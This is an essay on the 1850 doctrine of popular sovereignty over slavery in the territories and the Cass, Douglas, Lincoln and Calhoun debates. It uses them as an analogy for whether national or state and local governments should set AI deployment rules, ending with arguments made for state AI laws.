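# Popular sovereignty in the 1850 territories and local control of AI deployment rules

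## What Congress left to the settlers in 1850, and the question for AI

Popular sovereignty was the doctrine that the settlers of a US territory, not Congress, should decide whether slavery was legal there. Congress applied this doctrine in September 1850, when it set up governments for the Utah and New Mexico territories without ruling on slavery in either. The two acts were part of a package known as the Compromise of 1850, which for about four years eased a dispute that had led to talk of secession.

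Legislatures now face a similar question about who should write the deployment rules for artificial intelligence, meaning the legal conditions on releasing, selling or using an AI system (rules on how a company trains one are a separate matter). A national legislature can write them itself, or leave them to states, counties and cities, or to sectoral regulators, which are authorities responsible for one field, such as medicines, banking or road safety. The settlement of 1850 is a tempting model because Congress could not agree on an answer and left the question to the settlers. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for AI, so it has to be judged on its details. The hardest one is that an AI system released under one state's lenient rule can hurt people in a state with a strict rule.

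### Why the land taken from Mexico reopened the question

A territory was land that the United States governed under an act of Congress and that had not yet become a state. Its voters elected a legislature and a nonvoting delegate to the House of Representatives, while the president appointed the governor and judges. Most people expected a territory to become a state eventually. Each new state added two senators, so slavery in a territory affected the balance of power in Washington as well as the people living there.

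Before 1850, Congress had dealt with slavery in the territories in more than one way. The historian Christopher Childers recounts in *Popular Sovereignty* that Congress banned slavery in the Northwest Territory, north of the Ohio River, in 1787. Three years later it let the territories south of the river decide for themselves, and they promptly established slavery. In the Missouri Compromise of 1820, Congress admitted Missouri as a slave state and Maine as a free one. Section 8 of the Missouri act, transcribed in the National Archives' *Missouri Compromise (1820)*, "forever prohibited" slavery in the rest of the Louisiana Purchase north of latitude 36°30′ but imposed no ban south of that line.

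That line did not apply to the land taken from Mexico, since section 8 covered only territory that France had ceded. The war of 1846 to 1848 gave the United States present-day California, Nevada and Utah, most of Arizona, and parts of New Mexico, Colorado and Wyoming. Congress had to decide whether to allow slavery in this land, where Mexico had prohibited it. Then prospectors found gold in California, the population jumped, and Californians asked to enter the Union as a free state without first becoming a territory.

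On January 29, 1850, Henry Clay, a Whig senator who had helped settle the Missouri crisis thirty years earlier, proposed a plan in eight resolutions, which Teaching American History reprints in *Compromise of 1850*. In the second, Clay reasoned that slavery had no legal existence in the land acquired from Mexico and was "not likely to be introduced" there, so it was "inexpedient" for Congress to introduce or exclude it. He was making a forecast more than stating a principle, and if he was right about the climate and geography, Congress gave up very little by staying silent.

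The Senate broke up the combined bill on July 31. Stephen Douglas, a Democratic senator from Illinois, then steered its parts through as separate measures, and five became law in September:

- California entered as a free state.
- Texas gave up its claim to much of New Mexico for $10 million, and the same act organized New Mexico as a territory.
- Utah became a territory under an act of its own.
- A harsher law required the return of people who had escaped from slavery.
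- The slave trade, though not slavery, ended in the District of Columbia.

*Compromise of 1850*, from Milestone Documents, reports close House votes on the bills that left slavery's future open, 108 to 97 for Texas and New Mexico and 97 to 85 for Utah. The California bill passed by a wider margin, 150 to 56.

### What the two acts provide

In 1850, Congress promised Utah and New Mexico a choice about slavery only for when they became states, though short accounts of the compromise often say more broadly that it let the settlers choose. Section 1 of *An Act to establish a Territorial Government for Utah* provided that the territory, when admitted as a state, would enter the Union "with or without slavery", as its constitution provided at that time. Section 2 of the *Organic Act Establishing the Territory of New Mexico* contains the same promise (an organic act is the statute that creates a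 territory's government). Congress set no date for admission, and New Mexico did not become a state until 1912.

The clause on legislative power, section 6 for Utah and section 7 for New Mexico, is the important one for the years in between. Congress gave each legislature authority over "all rightful subjects of legislation" consistent with the Constitution and the act itself, but barred it from interfering with the federal government's first sale of public land, taxing federal property, or taxing non-residents' property more heavily than residents'. These exceptions do not include slavery. Clay's committee had added words forbidding the legislature to act on African slavery, but the Senate struck them out on July 31.

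A northerner could take that deletion as proof that the settlers were free to ban slavery immediately. But a southerner who believed that the Constitution protected slave property could answer that, even without the committee's words, a ban was not a "rightful" subject of legislation.

Whatever power the settlers had was subject to federal control. The governor, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent, had to approve every law before it took effect, and neither act gave the legislature a way to override a refusal. Every law then went to Congress, and any that Congress disapproved became "null and of no effect". As late as 1892, New Mexico's territorial supreme court held in *Territory v. Hicks* that Congress could revise or revoke the legislature's work at its discretion.

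Only some settlers could vote in the first election. Section 5 of the Utah act and section 6 of New Mexico's limited it to free white men over twenty-one who already lived in the territory and were US citizens, including former Mexicans whose citizenship the peace treaty recognized. Each territory's legislature could set the qualifications for later elections. Enslaved people had no part in the choice about their own freedom.

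Congress plainly expected legal disputes over slavery in the territories, because it made them easier to appeal to the Supreme Court. An ordinary appeal from Utah's highest court required more than $1,000 at stake. In section 9 of Utah's act, Congress waived that threshold for any case over title to slaves. It also allowed appeals on writs of habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging a detention, where a person's freedom was in question. New Mexico's act has a matching provision. The legal historian William Wiecek, in *Compromise of 1850*, calls this an attempt to solve "a politically insoluble problem by nonpolitical means".

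The two acts are nearly identical, but one difference concerns slavery. The U.S. Congress added section 19 only to the New Mexico act, providing that no citizen could lose life, liberty or property there except by the judgment of his peers and "the laws of the land". According to the commentary in Milestone Documents, Robert Toombs of Georgia had proposed the amendment to protect slaveholders, but the final wording seems to do the opposite, since the laws of the land could mean the Mexican laws that prohibited slavery.

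Neither act settled the most important question, whether a territorial legislature could bar slavery before statehood. Childers (2010), in *Popular sovereignty, slavery in the territories, and the South, 1785-1860*, explains that if the first legislature could ban slavery, slaveholders would never arrive in numbers, and the vote at statehood would be a formality. Southerners therefore insisted that a territory gained the power to decide only when it drafted a state constitution. Northern Democrats such as Douglas came to hold that the people could act at any time through their legislature. Each side could vote for the same text while interpreting it differently. Childers traces the doctrine's ultimate failure to this disagreement over how the people would exercise self-government.

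### The four options on the table

Local choice was one of four ways to deal with the Mexican land, and each had organized support.

The first was a national ban. In August 1846 David Wilmot, a Democratic congressman from Pennsylvania, moved to make a war appropriation conditional on a permanent ban on slavery in any territory taken from Mexico. He borrowed the language from the Northwest Ordinance of 1787. The House passed the Wilmot Proviso, and passed it again in February 1847 by 115 to 106. The Senate never passed it; southern opposition was stronger there, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center.

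Others wanted to extend the Missouri Compromise line to the Pacific, which would have left most of present-day New Mexico and Arizona, along with southern California, open to slavery. The House rejected this by 89 to 54 in 1846 and by 109 to 82 in 1847, the second time on a motion from Douglas, who had not yet settled on local choice. A convention of southern delegates at Nashville asked for the line again in June 1850. *Stephen A. Douglas and a Doomed Doctrine*, a review essay on two histories of the period, argues that the line's clarity was its flaw as a compromise, and that popular sovereignty could attract both sections because it was "gloriously ambiguous".

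The best-known statement of local choice is a December 1847 letter by Lewis Cass, a Michigan senator who became the Democratic candidate for president the next year. President Zachary Taylor, a Whig, preferred a variant that would skip the territorial stage and admit California and New Mexico directly as states. California more or less followed that course, after a convention there voted unanimously in 1849 to prohibit slavery.

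The last option was a national guarantee of the slaveholder's right to enter. John C. Calhoun, in the *Text of Calhoun's Speech* of June 27, 1848, told the Senate that the slaveholding states desired "no action of the Government". They asked only that every territory stay open to all citizens until statehood, when its inhabitants could form whatever government suited them. In practice, this would have prevented both Congress and the settlers from excluding slavery before statehood. Some of Calhoun's allies wanted more. The Alabama Platform of 1848 called for a federal law to override Mexico's antislavery statutes, and the Democratic national convention rejected it by 216 votes to 36.

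### The matching structures for AI

Each of these options has a counterpart in the ways a country could assign authority over AI deployment.

| Option for the Mexican land | Who would decide about slavery | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| National ban (Wilmot Proviso) | Congress, with one answer for all of it | National standard: one deployment rule for the whole country |
| Dividing line (36°30′ to the Pacific) | Congress, with a ban on one side only | Split by subject: national law takes some uses of AI and leaves the rest |
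| Local choice (popular sovereignty) | The settlers, at a time in dispute | Local rules: each state, county or city writes its own |
| National guarantee (Calhoun) | Neither Congress nor the settlers before statehood | National bar on local rules |

The two cases are similar in structure, but this implies no moral equivalence. Slavery was the ownership of human beings, and nothing in the regulation of software compares with it. The options need not match in content either, since the Wilmot Proviso was a prohibition, whereas a national AI standard could be strict or very mild.

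The second row needed the most adjustment. People can use the same software on either side of a parallel of latitude, so the AI version divides subjects instead of land. For instance, national law might govern the release of the most capable models, while states decide how landlords may use AI to screen tenants. A federal sectoral regulator also belongs in this row because its authority covers the whole country but only one field. A state's own insurance or medical regulator belongs with local rules.

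The comparison in the third row is less exact. A territorial legislature in 1850 had only the powers that Congress delegated to it, and Congress could void its laws for any reason. An American city is in much the same position relative to its state, as is a regulator relative to the legislature that created it. But a state's power to legislate does not come from Congress, which can override state law only by acting within its own constitutional powers. The 1850 arrangement therefore resembles a grant of authority to cities or agencies more closely than it resembles the AI laws that American states already pass under their own authority.

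### Spillovers and the ways national law can displace local law

The usual argument for local rules is local fit, meaning that each jurisdiction can match a rule to its own needs and preferences. A counterargument is spillover, a benefit or harm that one jurisdiction's choice brings to people outside it. For example, a town may license a smelter for the jobs, and the smoke may drift into the next county. Strict rules can also burden outsiders. If one state's law leads a manufacturer to redesign a product it sells everywhere, firms or customers in other states bear part of the expense, which is an exported compliance cost.

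National governments often respond to spillovers with preemption, in which federal law displaces state or local law. For example, a town that dislikes aircraft noise cannot write its own flight rules, because federal aviation law controls the airspace.

Preemption can limit local rules to different degrees. A national floor is a minimum standard that local rules may exceed. Under the federal minimum wage, for example, a state may require higher pay, but employers covered by the federal law must pay at least the federal rate even if the state minimum is lower. A uniform rule is a national standard that local rules may neither weaken nor exceed. For example, a state cannot require its own layout or list of nutrients for the nutrition panel on packaged food.

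Suppose a state requires clinics to tell patients whenever a chatbot is answering their questions. If Congress sets a national floor on disclosure, the state can enforce its rule as long as the rule requires at least as much disclosure as the floor. If Congress sets a uniform rule, the state can enforce its own only if the requirements are the same. If Congress simply bars local AI rules, the state can't enforce its rule, and clinics don't have to tell patients about the chatbot unless Congress has written its own disclosure rule.

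## The dispute of the 1850s: local choice, a national ban or a national guarantee

A. O. P. Nicholson of Nashville asked Lewis Cass, who wanted the Democratic nomination for president, what he thought of the Wilmot Proviso. In a letter dated December 24, 1847, Cass admitted that his opinion had changed and said Congress should leave the question of slavery to the people of each territory. The *Washington Union* printed the letter six days later.

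### Cass's argument for keeping Congress out

Cass rested his constitutional argument on one clause of Article IV, which lets Congress make "needful rules and regulations" for the territory and other property of the United States. He read this as a power to sell public land and take care of arsenals, dockyards and ships, but not to govern the lives of the people who settled on the land. He pointed out that the Constitution separately lets Congress legislate for forts and dockyards bought with a state's consent, which would be pointless if the clause about property already included a general power to make laws. He also asked what would stop Congress from abolishing the relation of husband and wife in a territory if it could abolish the relation of master and servant there.

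Congress had governed territories for sixty years and had banned slavery in some of them, which counted against this reading. Cass replied that somebody had to set up governments in new country, so Congress had stretched its powers out of necessity. He thought it should do no more than necessary: create a government, provide for eventual statehood, and leave the rest to the inhabitants. The blogger elektratig (2010), who reprints the letter in *Lewis Cass's Nicholson Letter*, calls the constitutional position clearly wrong and this answer uneasy. The acts of 1850 support that criticism. Cass backed them, yet they gave Congress much more control than a landlord has, by letting it void any law that a territorial legislature passed.

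Cass next argued that settlers were "just as capable" of running their internal affairs as the people of the states. He thought a congressional ban would insult their intelligence, and their territorial status would soon end anyway. But he added that they could govern themselves "at any rate" once Congress admitted them as a state, and a southern reader could take that phrase to mean that they had to wait until then.

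Cass also thought that a national fight over slavery endangered the Union. He believed that questions dividing the country by region were the most dangerous kind, as George Washington had warned in his Farewell Address, and that the Proviso would "sow the seeds of future discord". Some of Cass's reasons concerned the war with Mexico. He expected Congress to withhold money for the army if the Proviso looked likely to pass. He also expected more than a third of the Senate, enough to defeat a treaty, to reject any peace that added land under the Proviso. These reasons no longer applied once the Senate approved the peace treaty without the Proviso in March 1848.

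A more lasting reason to oppose a ban was that it could bind only a territory. Once admitted, a state could legalize slavery in its own constitution, so the country would be risking the Union to keep slavery out for a few years. Cass underrated the effect of those years, because slaveholders would settle elsewhere while the ban lasted, and most of the people who eventually wrote the state constitution would not own slaves.

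Finally, Cass answered readers who feared that local choice would let slavery grow. He wrote that it was "not a question of the increase, but of the diffusion of slavery". He argued that the ban would neither free anyone nor prevent anyone from being enslaved. Without it, the same number of enslaved people would live on more land, and where crowding had made food scarce, moving might even ease their lives. Cass also doubted that slavery would go west at all, and quoted two members of President Polk's cabinet, James Buchanan and Robert Walker, who thought that the soil, the climate or the existing population would keep it out.

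Taking an enslaved man from Virginia to New Mexico does not in itself enslave anyone new, but the census gives little support for Cass's claim that the amount of slavery would be the same whether its area grew or not. The census counted about 1.2 million enslaved people in the United States in 1810, two years after Congress's ban on importing slaves took effect, and about 3.2 million in 1850. Between those counts, slaveholders carried cotton and slavery across Alabama, Mississippi and Arkansas and into Texas.

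Those figures do not prove that new land caused the growth, since most of it came from births, and enslaved women had children in the old states too. New land more likely raised the price of enslaved people, because planters opening new fields bid for workers. An owner in Virginia who could sell people west at a high price had more to lose by freeing them. Diffusion could therefore prolong slavery even if the move itself did not increase the number of people enslaved.

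Cass's two reassurances also conflict. If slavery could not survive in the new territories, no enslaved person would gain more room by moving there, and southerners would lose nothing from a ban.

### Douglas and the variety of local laws

Stephen Douglas turned Cass's advice into a general principle. In January 1854, as chairman of the Senate Committee on Territories, he reported a bill to organize Nebraska, in the northern part of the Louisiana Purchase. The bill that became law on May 30 created two territories, Kansas and Nebraska. It also repealed section 8 of the Missouri act, which had banned slavery there since 1820, and let the inhabitants decide whether to allow it. Douglas's committee explained that the settlement of 1850 had been meant to take the question of slavery out of Congress and leave it to those "immediately interested in and alone responsible for its consequences". His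 opponents did not accept that the inhabitants alone were responsible for those consequences.

In *Nebraska Territory*, his Senate speech of January 30, Douglas told northerners that local choice had a better record against slavery than Congress did. By his count, twelve of the thirteen states held slaves when the framers wrote the Constitution, and six had since become free without a federal order: New Hampshire, Connecticut, Rhode Island, New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Congress had tried to exclude slavery from the Northwest Territory, but Douglas said it had failed because Illinois settlers kept slaves under their own territorial laws, in defiance of the ordinance of 1787.

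This is good evidence that a distant legislature cannot easily enforce a ban that local officials dislike, but weaker evidence for local choice as a way to end slavery. The six states that abolished slavery were northern, and their farms depended on it much less than the plantations did. South Carolina, Georgia and Virginia, which Douglas listed beside them, had the same freedom to choose and kept slavery. The ordinance did not fail entirely, since Illinois and the other states formed from the Northwest Territory all entered the Union as free states.

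Douglas also valued variety for its own sake. Tony Williams, in an essay for Constituting America, quotes him as saying that a republic so broad must have "a corresponding variety of local laws". On this view, slavery might suit Virginia and not Massachusetts, and the country would never be at peace if it imposed one rule everywhere.

Douglas made a legal case for popular sovereignty in *Harper's Magazine* in September 1859, two years after the Supreme Court held in the Dred Scott case that Congress could not exclude slavery from a territory. His essay, *The Dividing Line Between Federal and Local Authority*, drew on the quarrel between Britain and its American colonies. It argued that the colonists had conceded control of war, treaties, money and trade to the British government but claimed their "internal polity", including slavery, for their own legislatures. In 1764 South Carolina imposed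 a £100 penalty for each enslaved person brought in, Georgia began with a ban and later dropped it, and Rhode Island limited a slave's service to ten years. Douglas concluded that Americans in the territories had inherited the right the colonists fought for, and that Congress could give a territory power over any domestic matter that did not "affect the general welfare of the Republic".

The colonial laws show that each legislature claimed authority over slavery, but not that the effects of slavery stayed inside each colony. One of Douglas's own examples suggests that the colonists knew they did not. In October 1774 the Continental Congress agreed that no one would import slaves, or buy any newly imported, after December 1. Douglas cited this as part of the struggle for local self-government, but the colonies had also decided that the slave trade needed a common rule.

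### Lincoln on the nation's interest

Abraham Lincoln, an Illinois lawyer who had served one term in Congress as a Whig, returned to politics to oppose the Kansas-Nebraska Act. He answered Douglas at Peoria on October 16, 1854, in a speech that Teaching American History reprints in part as *Speech on the Repeal of the Missouri Compromise*. He wanted Congress to restore the ban on slavery north of 36°30′.

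Lincoln accepted local self-government as a general principle. He called the doctrine "absolutely and eternally right" and said that communities, like individuals, should do as they pleased with what was exclusively their own. He had no wish to meddle with the oyster laws of Virginia or "the cranberry laws of Indiana". In the *Electric Cord Speech* of 1858, he added the liquor laws of Maine and stated the rule that a state could do what it liked with concerns that "interfere with the right of no other State", while the federal government should deal only with what concerned the whole.

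Lincoln in 1858 and Douglas in *Harper's* a year later drew similar lines. Both would leave local matters to local people and general matters to Congress, but they disagreed about which kind slavery was. Any grant of local power over AI would first require the same sorting. A county's rule on chatbots in its own offices is much like Indiana's cranberry laws, which Lincoln considered a local matter. A state's decision to allow the sale of voice-cloning software is a general matter, because the buyers can telephone anyone in the country.

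Lincoln gave several reasons why slavery in Nebraska concerned people who would never live there. He said the nation wanted the territories as "homes of free white people", and that poor white people moved away from slave states, not to them. This argument appealed to the interests of white voters and gave Black Americans no share in the land. He also pointed to the legal duty of free states to catch and return people who escaped from slavery, a "dirty, disagreeable job" that every new slave state would enlarge.

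His most exact argument concerned votes. The Constitution gave each state seats in the House of Representatives according to its population, and for this purpose it counted five enslaved people as three. Each state's vote for president equaled its House seats plus its two senators, so the clause affected presidential elections as well. Enslaved people could not vote. Counting them gave more power to the white people who could. Lincoln compared two states:

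| | Maine | South Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| White population | 581,813 | 274,567 |
| Enslaved population | 0 | 384,984 |
| Population counted for House seats | 581,813 | 505,557 |
| House seats | 6 | 6 |
| Presidential electors | 8 | 8 |
| White people per House seat | 96,969 | 45,761 |

The counted population adds 230,990, three-fifths of South Carolina's enslaved people, to its white population. Like Lincoln, the table leaves out free Black residents, who were few in both states. A white resident of South Carolina had more than twice the representation of a white resident of Maine. At Maine's rate, South Carolina's white population would have had about three seats instead of six.

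Lincoln said the three-fifths clause gave the slave states twenty extra House seats, seven more than the majority by which the House had passed the Kansas-Nebraska Act. He implied that the clause had carried the bill, which is true only if nearly all of those twenty extra members voted for it. Lincoln did not try to show that they had, and his main point did not depend on it. He accepted the clause for the existing states because it was in the Constitution, but he would not accept that a few settlers in Nebraska could bring in new partners "on the same degrading terms" and so reduce the weight of his own vote in Illinois. He said he was "somewhat concerned" in the question of whether he was to be a whole man or half of one, compared with others.

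Abridged versions of the speech, including Matthew Pinsker's for Dickinson College, *Speech at Peoria, Illinois*, often omit this passage. Their readers see the moral argument against slavery but miss the argument about spillover, which a listener could accept without caring about enslaved people.

The effect of the three-fifths clause depended on how many enslaved people arrived in a territory. If Cass was right about soil and climate, a new slave state in the West would have gained few House seats from the clause, but it would still have had two senators. In his diffusion argument, Cass overlooked that spreading the same number of enslaved people over more states would have given slaveholders more votes in the Senate.

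Lincoln also attacked the idea that a question belongs to those most interested in it. If that were the rule, he said, each settler should decide for himself whether to hold slaves. He asked why thirty-one citizens of Nebraska had a better moral right to bind the thirty-second than the thirty-one states of 1854 had to bind the next one. The argument shows that "let the people decide" does not specify which people, so a defender of local choice needs a separate reason for choosing the territory over the individual settler or the nation. It does not prove that Congress is the right level.

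Under popular sovereignty, a territory's early voters would be deciding for a much larger population that had not yet arrived. Lincoln said that the first few settlers could bring slavery in, and the many who came later could not easily get it out. He had heard people in the slave states say they would be better off without slavery if they could get rid of it.

### Lincoln on consent

Lincoln's other objection concerned the people whom the settlers proposed to own, and it would have applied even if slavery had no effects outside the territory.

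Lincoln argued that if a Black man was not a man, a white man could do as he pleased with him as a matter of self-government. But if he was a man, it was "a total destruction of self-government" to say that he should not govern himself. A white man practiced self-government when he governed himself, but despotism when he also governed another man. Douglas liked to mock his opponents for saying that white settlers were good enough to govern themselves but not to govern a few Black people. Lincoln replied that the settlers were probably as good as people anywhere, but that no one was "good enough to govern another man, without that other's consent".

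Lincoln then tried to show that white southerners already accepted his premise. In 1820 their representatives had joined the North in making the African slave trade a crime punishable by death, though nobody thought of hanging a man for selling wild horses. White southerners refused to shake hands with slave dealers, but not with dealers in corn or cattle. And the United States had 433,643 free Black people, who at $500 each would have been worth more than $200 million as property. They had been slaves or were descended from slaves, and Lincoln asked what other than a sense of justice could have led owners to give up so much money.

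Lincoln used the slave trade against the diffusion argument too. Supporters of the Kansas-Nebraska Act said that taking slaves to Nebraska did not make slaves of free people. Lincoln answered that the African slave trader could say the same, since he bought people whom others had already enslaved. He argued that if settlers had a sacred right to hold slaves, they should also have the right to buy them where they were cheapest. Congress had made the African slave trade a capital crime, so it had already rejected the idea that moving enslaved people was harmless.

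Lincoln did not apply the principle of consent in full. "Allow ALL the governed an equal voice in the government," he told the Peoria crowd, but he then denied that he wanted political and social equality between the races. By that principle alone, slavery was as wrong in Georgia as in Nebraska, yet Lincoln would leave it alone in the states where it existed and would accept a law for returning fugitives. He did not oppose it in those states because of the Constitution and because he did not know how to end it where it was established. "If all earthly power were given me, I should not know what to do," he said. He held that necessity could excuse slavery where it already existed but not a decision to extend it.

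### How Douglas replied

Douglas had already answered much of this at Peoria, where he spoke for nearly three hours before Lincoln's speech. His words survive in extracts that the *Peoria Daily Union* printed on October 21 and that also appear in a 1952 pamphlet, *Abraham Lincoln's Speech at Peoria, Illinois*.

Douglas replied to the moral objection that it "would not do" for his opponents to answer him with the horrors of slavery, because these had no connection with the principle in dispute, which was who should decide. He argued that Northerners who moved west were as capable of managing their domestic affairs as those who stayed behind. Congress let them make laws on everything that affected white people, he said, and then told them they lacked the intelligence "to legislate for the black man".

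A defender of local choice has to say something like this, because a rule about who decides is useless if it applies only when the decision is right. But the reply depends on counting only white people as the people of a territory, which Lincoln refused to do. If the enslaved are also counted among the governed, the horrors of slavery are evidence of what happens to people who have no vote.

Douglas was more effective when he attacked his opponents' consistency. In 1848 he had moved to extend the Missouri line to the Pacific. The Senate agreed, but the House defeated the bill, and Lincoln, then a member, voted against it. Douglas said antislavery newspapers had called him a traitor for supporting the line and now called him one for abandoning it. In 1853 the House had voted 129 to 29 to organize Washington Territory, in the far Northwest, on the same principle as Nebraska, and no more than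 three or four northern Whigs had opposed it. Douglas asked why northern Whigs had voted for the principle if it was infamous.

This weakened the case of anyone who treated the line of 1820 as sacred. It weakened Lincoln's two objections less, because they did not depend on who had kept to the Missouri Compromise. A northern Whig could also accept local choice for Washington Territory, where few people expected slavery, without accepting it for Kansas, which bordered the slave state of Missouri.

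In 1859 Douglas quoted Lincoln's prediction of the year before that the country would become "all one thing or all the other". He argued that the Republicans, the new antislavery party, could never leave slavery alone in the southern states if they believed this, and so there could be no peace while they held power. The unfinished part of Lincoln's consent argument gave this some force. But the *Harper's* essay does not answer the three-fifths argument. In it, Douglas puts slavery among the matters that do not affect the general welfare, without explaining how a citizen of Maine could be unaffected by a rule that halved the relative weight of his vote.

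Both men claimed to be protecting the Union. Douglas's committee had promised in January 1854 that local choice would end the agitation. Nine months later, at Peoria, Lincoln said that local choice had revived a quarrel which earlier laws had settled for all American territory. He said he would consent to extending slavery to keep the Union from breaking up, but he could not see how this measure would do that. Lincoln's forecast proved more accurate, since fighting followed in Kansas.

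### Calhoun and Davis on common property

John C. Calhoun read Article IV much as Cass did but drew a different conclusion. If Congress could not exclude slavery from a territory, he saw no reason why the first few thousand settlers should be able to.

Calhoun made his fullest statement in his speech of June 27, 1848, on the government of Oregon, which Civil War Notebook (2024) reprints. He argued that the states were equal members of a federal union and that the Constitution recognized property in slaves, since it counted them for House seats and provided for the return of those who escaped. The United States, he said, had bought its territories out of the "common funds of all the States" or won them with the men and money of all. As the agent of all the states, Congress could not take what they owned together and reserve it for the citizens of some. Northerners who disagreed had to show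 that the Constitution specifically granted Congress this power, or that the power unavoidably followed from a specific grant.

The precedents were a problem for Calhoun, as they were for Cass. He explained the ordinance of 1787 as a bargain in which the South accepted a ban north of the Ohio River in return for a promise to send back fugitives. He complained that most of the states formed there had broken that promise. But he saw no such bargain in the Missouri Compromise, which he said northern votes had imposed on an almost united South. That was inaccurate, since the House approved the line in 1820 by 134 to 42, with southern members about evenly divided.

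Calhoun accepted local choice only at statehood. One of his resolutions of February 19, 1847, which appears in a Senate speech by Houston in *The Writings of Sam Houston, Volume V*, stated that a people forming a state constitution had an "unconditional right" to choose their own government. A few days before he died in March 1850, he dictated further resolutions, printed as *Senator John C. Calhoun's Resolutions*, in which he insisted on the "full and equal rights" of the southern states in the land taken from Mexico.

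Calhoun was also concerned about the balance in the Senate. He was too ill to deliver his speech of March 4, 1850, so James Mason of Virginia read it for him, according to the printed *Address of the Hon. John C. Calhoun*. In this *Speech against Clay's Compromise Measures*, Calhoun calculated that if the North kept slavery out of the new land, there would be twenty northern states to fourteen southern ones before the decade ended, and forty northern senators to twenty-eight. Although he feared too few slave states and Lincoln feared more, they agreed that slavery in a territory changed the balance of power for everyone else, so neither could treat it as the settlers' private business.

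Jefferson Davis, a senator from Mississippi who later became president of the Confederacy, carried the argument into the debate on the 1850 acts. In his speech *Slavery in the Territories*, on February 13 and 14, he denied that Congress had any power over slavery in the Mexican land. On May 15 he moved to bar the new legislatures from interfering with slave property, while leaving them free to pass laws protecting it. When Henry Clay asked whether he meant that slaveholders could bring slaves in against the existing local law and keep them there, Davis answered, "I do mean to say it."

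He also found a weak point in the northern Democrats' position. Cass and Douglas held that Congress had no power over slavery in a territory, but the territorial legislature got its powers from Congress, so they had to explain how Congress could hand over a power it did not have. Douglas took nine years to publish a full reply. In *The Dividing Line* he argued that Congress does this regularly when it creates courts and gives them the power to decide cases, though it cannot decide a case itself. It could likewise create a legislature with power over domestic matters that Congress itself could not touch. However, the Constitution expressly says that Congress may set up courts and that judges hold the judicial power. It has no matching words for territorial legislatures, so Douglas had to infer their authority from the power to admit new states.

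Douglas answered the common-property claim itself with a historical example. Before the Revolution, Virginia taxed the import of slaves, and British merchants asked the king to stop it. According to Douglas, they argued that the colonies were the common property of the empire, won with common blood and treasure, so a few settlers had no right to shut out other subjects' slaves. The king agreed. In 1776 Virginia listed this "inhuman use of the Royal negative" among its reasons for independence. Douglas quoted Virginia's complaint from a legal commentary, but he gave no source for the merchants' reasoning, and its wording is suspiciously close to Calhoun's.

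In his speech at Peoria, Lincoln challenged the description of slaves as "property". He said the South's demand for equal treatment meant that because he did not object to a man taking his hog to Nebraska, he must not object to a man taking his slave. He called this "perfectly logical, if there is no difference between hogs and Negroes".

The argument has two further weaknesses that do not depend on the morality of slavery. First, a ban on slavery did not exclude southerners. Any citizen of Georgia could move to a free territory on the same terms as a citizen of Ohio, and most white southern families owned no slaves. Second, common ownership is at least as good a reason for shared rules as for open entry. People who own a field together usually decide together what anyone may do in it, and Congress was the body that could decide for all the states.

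The Senate had voted on all of these positions in 1850, as Douglas recounts in his essay. Davis's amendment lost by 30 votes to 25. Salmon Chase of Ohio proposed stating that nothing in the bill permitted slavery, which lost by the same margin. William Seward of New York moved an outright ban, which lost by 33 to 23. The July 31 motion to strike out the clause on African slavery passed by 32 to 19. Douglas wrote in 1859 that this vote had established the settlers' right to decide through their legislatures. But Clay had told the Senate during the debate that he was content to leave the existing law in place, and that the country's highest court could settle any disagreement about what it meant.

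## The case for state, local and sectoral AI rules

Douglas argued that a broad republic needs varied local laws, and that the people who live with a rule should write it. Defenders of local AI rules from both parties make a similar argument. Many of them wrote in 2025 against a provision in a congressional bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, though the White House has since looked for other ways to displace state law.

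### What the defenders of local rules argue

Justin Haskins, a senior fellow at the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, made the conservative case for state AI rules in *Federalism doesn't end with artificial intelligence*, published in the Washington Examiner. He argued that Republicans who trust the government closest to the people on education and energy should also trust it on AI. He wrote that voters in Texas, Tennessee and Florida have strong views on liberty and privacy, and that their legislatures should not need federal permission to act on them.

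Haskins thought local officials were best placed to decide on AI in schools, the protection of biometric data such as face scans, and AI impersonations of election officials. Schools are his best example, because a school board can find out how its pupils use chatbots, and parents in two districts may want different rules. Local knowledge helps less with impersonation, because voice-cloning software works the same way in Tennessee as in Vermont.

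He left national security and interstate commerce to Congress. The commerce exception could leave little for the states to regulate, since companies sell nearly all AI products across state lines. Where states need to coordinate, he preferred voluntary methods such as interstate compacts and the Uniform Commercial Code, a model business law that state legislatures adopt one by one.

The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier put more weight on experiment. They wrote in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) that the states' advantage over Washington is "speed and locality". They want states to try different rules and compare the results to inform better federal policy. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, likewise objected that the ten-year ban would have ended experiments as well as existing laws.

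Justice Louis Brandeis compared states to laboratories in 1932, writing that a state could try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". But a state rule about a product that anyone can download usually does carry some risk for other states.

State legislators have stressed that Congress has done very little. Gonzalez, Hester and six other legislators, from seven states in all, wrote *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a joint letter with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. They were responding to the policy writers Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, who had warned that a patchwork of state laws could hold back American AI. The legislators called this a false choice because the real alternative to the patchwork was almost no lasting federal law. They counted 31 states that had enacted AI laws or resolutions in 2024.

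This argument holds only as long as Congress does nothing. The letter's signers said they would welcome a comprehensive federal law "with teeth" but thought it unlikely. They also cited a poll in which 82% of voters supported a new federal agency for AI, which is evidence that voters want regulation but little evidence that they want it from the states. Similarly, the deadlock in Congress in 1850 explained why somebody else had to decide about slavery, but it did not show that the settlers would decide well.

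Defenders also say that local rules give citizens more places to be heard. Sanders and Schneier argued that if only Congress can regulate AI, companies can take their requests to Washington while state representatives are powerless to act for their constituents. In Colorado, for example, the attorney general took comments from any member of the public on draft AI rules from August to October 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, sent a lawyer to testify for stronger rules.

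The U.S. Chamber of Commerce used the same opening. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter signed by Crenshaw (2026), it asked for at least twelve months before the rules applied and welcomed "constructive revisions" that the state had already made after an earlier round of comments. Both groups are based in Washington. Extra places to be heard help those with the means to take part, and a trade association can follow fifty legislatures more easily than a tenant or a job applicant can follow one.

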